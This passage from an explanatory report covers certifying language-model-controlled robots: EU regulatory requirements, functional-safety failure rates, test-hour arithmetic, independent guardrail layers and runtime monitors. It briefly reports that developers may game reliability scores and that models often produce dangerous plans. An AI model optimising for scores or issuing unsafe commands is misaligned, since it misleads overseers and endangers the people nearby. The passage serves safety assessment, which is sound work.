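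Several of the Regulation's requirements bear directly on robots that follow language:

- Errors in the control system's logic, and foreseeable human errors during operation, must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
- Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

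These requirements describe results and leave the choice of tests to the manufacturer. The rules on control systems don't mention a paraphrase test or a long-task test, and they set no failure rate.

Some products also need approval from an outside body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require it. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The law's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts. A VLA that only moves the arm, while conventional equipment protects the staff, probably doesn't put the robot in this category.

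Article 15 of the EU AI Act relates more closely to stability. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. It sets no numerical threshold and names no paraphrase test either.

Since July 2026, Article 15 of the AI Act has not applied directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act under which most requirements for high-risk systems apply to a product only through the law for its sector. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself the machine.

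The same amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that could light the wrong burner beside a cook seems to meet that exception. But under the Act, high-risk status also depends on whether the product needs outside assessment, so the new requirements may not apply to some language-model robots at all.

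### Failure rates in the safety standards

Manufacturers usually show that they meet such laws by following technical standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which concerns the electronic and software functions that people rely on for protection, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SIL) and ISO 13849 defines performance levels (PL), and both tie each level to a range of dangerous failure rates. These are the ranges for functions that operate often or continuously:

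| Dangerous failures per million hours | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | PL a | – |
| 3 to 10 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | – | SIL 4 |

The rates apply to a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone reaches towards it, and don't measure how often the robot cooks the soup correctly. A robot with a PL d stop function could succeed at only 60% of its tasks, and a task success rate of 99% doesn't show that a robot has any safety function.

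None of the four standards appears to specify a paraphrase test or a long-task test for a language model. The current editions of IEC 61508 and ISO 13482 date from 2010 and 2014, before language-model robots existed, while ISO 13849 and ISO 10218 have newer editions from 2023 and 2025. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places IEC 61508 and ISO 10218 in a tradition that aims to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. If a VLA turns on the wrong burner because someone said "hob", the failure does not fit either category well, because no hardware has broken and no programmer has written a faulty line that an inspector could find.

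### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose the restaurant robot may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for PL d. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence from testing alone takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would need 125 days. A single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

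At 100 instructions an hour, the robot would receive 300 million instructions in three million hours, about 2,100 times the number of episodes in the LIBERO-Para study. Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter target in US aviation, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Laboratories cannot close this gap by testing more paraphrases, because the target corresponds to one dangerous event in 100 million instructions. Researchers disagree about what to use instead.

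### Minimum scores before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability scores to inform deployment decisions. An organisation could require minimum consistency and safety scores before it moves an agent from an isolated trial to normal use, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. The minimum scores should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

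They leave safety out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time would still get a high average. They warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that organisations could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early. They consider a good score necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

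This is a sensible way to reject unsuitable robots early. If a robot turns on the wrong appliance in one of every 20 rephrased requests, a test much shorter than three million hours can reveal the problem. But any threshold that a paraphrase test can practically check is far less strict than the target, and Rabanser and colleagues don't suggest numerical minimums for particular uses.

A buyer could also misread the name IndustrialVLA-Bench, since all the benchmark's tasks are simulated household tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that the variation they report between runs is descriptive and does not provide confidence intervals. Their "deployability" results cover computing time, memory, set-up effort and reproducibility, but not injury, so a high score on this benchmark cannot replace certification.

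### An independent protective layer

A second group of researchers wants safety to depend as little as possible on the language model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a separate safety layer that the model cannot bypass. One part of the layer would screen plans before the robot acts on them, and another would check each movement command against physical limits.

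The paper considers two alternatives to the combined layer. Developers could train the model itself to behave safely, which improves its usual behaviour but leaves nothing to stop an unsafe action when the training fails. Or they could add a single external filter, which would catch only some hazards. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. A language model that reviews plans may detect this danger but is too slow to prevent a collision. This is a position paper and gives no failure rate for the combined layer.

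Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype of the physical part. They used a language model only during design, to help turn the text of ISO 13849 into a rule that engineers could check. While the robot runs, two small computers apply the rule to the distance d between the person and the robot:

d ≥ v × T + 1.5b

Here v is the highest speed at which the robot and a person could approach each other, T is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, and b is the robot's longest braking distance. If v is 2 metres per second, T is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.2 metres, the robot must stop when the person comes within half a metre.

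The main attraction of such a layer is that its rule doesn't use the instruction, so rephrasing a request can't change when the robot stops. However, a neural network still has to find the person in the camera image. The second computer helps if the first one breaks, but if both use the same kind of detector, both may miss a cook who is partly hidden behind a trolley. Huang, Zhang and colleagues present the prototype as a practical path towards PL d and don't claim it is certified.

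A distance rule also can't prevent a robot from lighting a burner under an empty pan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks each command for such hazards before the robot plans anything. A language model lists the possible hazards in the command, the surroundings and the available information about the user. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or request missing information from a person. It must not authorise a command if it finds a hazard for which it has no prepared safeguards. Each authorised task has conditions that must hold throughout, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that require an immediate stop.

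In tests on 230 commands, in 30 simulated scenarios and on a physical robot, SafeGate reportedly accepted far fewer defective commands while still accepting most harmless ones. But its fixed rules can act only on hazards that the language model has listed. If that list changes when someone rephrases the command, the gate is also sensitive to phrasing. A tester should therefore run the paraphrase list on the gate as well as on the robot.

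### Evidence from robots in use

Other researchers want regulators to consider evidence from robots in operation when deciding whether to approve them. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that nobody can fully verify the inner workings of a language model in advance. Regulators could instead require monitors that check a running robot's behaviour against formal rules, such as the rule about an unattended stove. Certifiers would have to accept the monitors' records alongside traditional evidence. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments.

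Robots in service would accumulate operating hours faster than robots in a laboratory. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would complete three million hours in 375 days. But staff and customers would bear the risk during that time, so the decision to deploy the robots would need some other justification.

Records from use can show how often the protective layer blocks unsafe commands, because the software can log each block. If a robot issued one such command an hour, the log would soon give a good estimate of the rate. The log won't include unsafe commands that the layer failed to recognise, so finding those requires an independent source, such as accident reports or people who review recordings. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports can't give a failure rate unless someone also records the hours or tasks during which the incidents occurred.

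The Machinery Regulation already requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. These records are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements, and they don't replace assessment before sale.

These approaches can work together, and the safety of a robot beside people has to depend mainly on the protective layer, because it is the only one of the three that can reduce the danger from a bad command after the model has issued it. Minimum scores can limit how often the layer has to act, and records from use can show whether the manufacturer's assumptions were right.

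### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case makes those assumptions explicit. Suppose the restaurant robot's protective layer checks every command before the arm moves. A fragment of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot causes at most one dangerous event per million hours | The calculation from the claims below |
| Staff give at most 100 instructions an hour | Records from a supervised trial |
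| At most 1% of instructions lead to an unsafe command | Tests with realistic wordings and task lengths, scored for danger |
| The layer misses at most one unsafe command in 10,000 | Tests that send unsafe commands to the layer |
| The model and the layer do not fail for the same reasons | Analysis of shared sensors, software and models, with joint tests |

If N is the number of instructions per hour, u the share that lead to an unsafe command and q the share of unsafe commands that the layer misses, then

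dangerous events per hour = N × u × q = 100 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0001

The robot issues one unsafe command an hour, and one in 10,000 of these gets past the layer. That makes 100 dangerous events per million hours, which is 100 times the target. A restaurant chain with a thousand such robots would average one dangerous event every ten hours of operation.

The figures are invented, but a 1% rate of unsafe commands is not too pessimistic. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on planning tasks that each contained a hidden danger, such as having to put down a knife near a child. A plan that left the knife on the table instead of in a drawer could be valid but dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but more than 28% of its plans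 were dangerous. The safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, made dangerous plans for about 19% of tasks.

Most everyday instructions don't contain such a trap, and these models are from 2025. But if one instruction in 20 did, and a model handled a fifth of those dangerously, the overall rate of dangerous responses would be 1%.

The study also shows why a rising success rate is weak evidence of safety. Across the 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of two other rates:

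safe success ≈ share of valid plans × share of plans that avoid the danger

Among 18 open-source models, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and mostly rose with model size. The share that avoided the danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

Splitting the main claim into parts makes it much easier to test. About 30,000 independent commands without a miss would show that a layer misses fewer than one unsafe command in 10,000. A simulator can generate that many, and a test bench can send recorded commands to the layer without moving the arm. Testing the whole system directly would take 300 million instructions.

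The layer can also break down. With an unsafe command every hour, a broken layer would let one through within about an hour unless the robot detected the fault and stopped. The layer's rate of undetected breakdowns therefore adds almost directly to the total rate of dangerous events. At the upper limit of PL d, breakdowns alone would use up the allowance of one dangerous event per million hours. The PL rating doesn't cover dangers that a working layer fails to detect.

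### Where wording and task length enter

Rephrased instructions affect u, the share of instructions that lead to an unsafe command. If f(w) is the share of real requests with wording w, and u(w) is the chance that this wording leads to an unsafe command, then

u = Σ f(w)u(w)

Suppose 95% of the staff's requests use familiar wordings, with u(w) = 0.5%, and 5% use unfamiliar ones, with u(w) = 10.5%. The overall rate of unsafe commands is 0.475% + 0.525% = 1%. More than half of the unsafe commands therefore come from the 5% of requests with unfamiliar wordings.

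A tester can't use the failure rate from LIBERO-Para as u(w), because it doesn't measure danger. An arm that stops in mid-air after an odd request fails its task safely, while an arm told to turn on the stove can complete the task and still knock a bottle into the flame. The tester therefore has to score every episode for both success and danger, using the four outcomes from BeSafe-Bench. The tester also needs real requests to estimate f(w).

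Task length affects u because a longer task has more steps that can go wrong. If each step has an independent 0.2% chance of an unsafe command, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵ = 1.0% for a five-step task and 2.0% for a ten-step task. Splitting a ten-step job into two five-step jobs doesn't reduce the risk by itself, because the robot still takes ten steps. Splitting the job does help if the risk per step grows as a task goes on, or if someone checks the kitchen between the two jobs.

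The evidence on whether the risk per step grows on longer tasks is mixed. Zhang, Qu and colleagues found many more invalid plans as plan length increased, but only slightly more failures to avoid danger. The study's reference plans were short, however, averaging 5.2 actions for physical dangers and 4.3 for others such as breaches of privacy. In household tests by Zhan and colleagues, most models were much less safe on long tasks, though those tasks may have contained more hazards. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure the risk per step at each task length the robot will accept.

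### When one cause defeats both the model and the layer

The calculation multiplies u by q, which is correct only if the layer catches this model's unsafe commands as reliably as it caught those in its own test. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong answer.

In the restaurant, a greasy camera could hide a cook's hand from both the VLA and the layer. A planner and a gate that use the same language model could both take "the back one" to mean the wrong burner. Suppose a share c of unsafe commands has a cause that also defeats the layer. Then

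dangerous events per hour = N × u × (c + (1 − c)q)

If c is 1%, the rate is 100 × 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101 dangerous events per hour, or one about every 99 hours. This is about 100 times the original estimate and 10,000 times the target. Even if only one unsafe command in 10,000 has a shared cause, the rate is double the original estimate.

Separate sensors, different software and a layer that never reads the instruction all reduce the problem. The manufacturer should also test the layer on unsafe commands that the robot has produced, in the same scenes and with the same camera faults. Commands that an engineer invents, such as moving at twice the permitted speed, may be much easier to catch. A paraphrase search supplies realistic unsafe commands that nobody would have thought to write, which is probably its most valuable use in a safety case.

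### Limits on what the robot will accept

A manufacturer can also lower the risk by restricting how people use the robot, such as by accepting only approved phrasings, limiting the number of steps in a task or asking for confirmation before a hazardous action. The figures below continue the example, with 100 instructions an hour, and assume that each measure works independently of the others.

| Measures | Unsafe commands that reach the layer | Share the layer misses | Dangerous events per million hours |
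|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the layer | 1% of instructions | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Only familiar wordings | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| Familiar wordings, and staff catch 90% of unsafe commands at confirmation | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| The same, with a better layer | 0.05% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 |

Restricting a robot to approved phrasings is the easiest limit to test, because the tester can try each phrasing many times. But the robot has to reliably reject any other phrasing. If its software instead maps each request to the nearest approved phrasing, that mapping needs a separate test, because it could turn "don't light the burner" into "light the burner".

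The Machinery Regulation requires that when one control device can start several different actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This seems to cover an interface that accepts any sentence. A planner can show its next steps in words, so a cook may notice that it has chosen the wrong burner. A VLA writes no plan, so its display could only repeat the instruction, which would look correct even if the arm then did something else.

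The 90% figure is optimistic for a busy kitchen. Staff who had to confirm 100 instructions an hour would soon press the button without reading. Confirmation is more likely to work if the robot asks only before actions such as lighting a burner or lifting a pan of hot oil. A trial could measure this by occasionally displaying a wrong action, with the arm switched off, and counting how many people approve it.

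The robot also needs an ordinary stop button. The Regulation generally requires an emergency stop that is visible, quickly accessible and always available, as a backup to other protection. A spoken "stop" processed by the language model would be a poor replacement, because the model might misinterpret it or respond too late. *EmbodiedGovBench*, by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), proposes measuring how long a robot takes to ask for help, receive a person's decision and act on it. The approved limits for a robot at a stove should cover this delay.

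### Retesting after a model update

The safety case describes one version of the robot, but developers change models often. Pan and colleagues treat a reliability case as evidence that expires when the model, its data or its tools change. They would also count an update that a system makes to itself as a new version that needs its own tests.

The Machinery Regulation is less strict about which changes matter. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planned update that makes the robot misread "hob" might not meet this definition, even though it could make every earlier paraphrase result obsolete.

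The Regulation does require records that make retesting possible. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to it. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These records help little if the robot calls a language model over the internet under a name that always points to the latest version. The model could change without an upload to the robot, so the manufacturer should specify a fixed version and block automatic changes.

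After an update, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same wordings, task lengths and layouts and compare the results in pairs. An update could raise average success from 90% to 95% and still stop the robot from following "don't use the front burner", so every phrasing on the safety-critical list needs its own result. The tester also needs to search again for harmful wordings, because different models may handle different phrases badly.

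Longer tasks need a separate check. Qin, Luan and colleagues propose measuring how many chains of actions still work after an upgrade and how often the operator has to go back to the old version. A new grasping policy, for example, might put a pan down slightly further left and cause a later, unchanged step to fail.

If the protective layer stays the same, its hardware evidence remains valid. But the updated model may produce kinds of unsafe commands that the layer has never received, so q may change. The manufacturer should collect new unsafe commands from the updated robot and test the layer on them before release. Showing again that the layer misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take another 30,000 independent commands without a miss. A company that updates its model every month would have to automate most of this work or release fewer updates.
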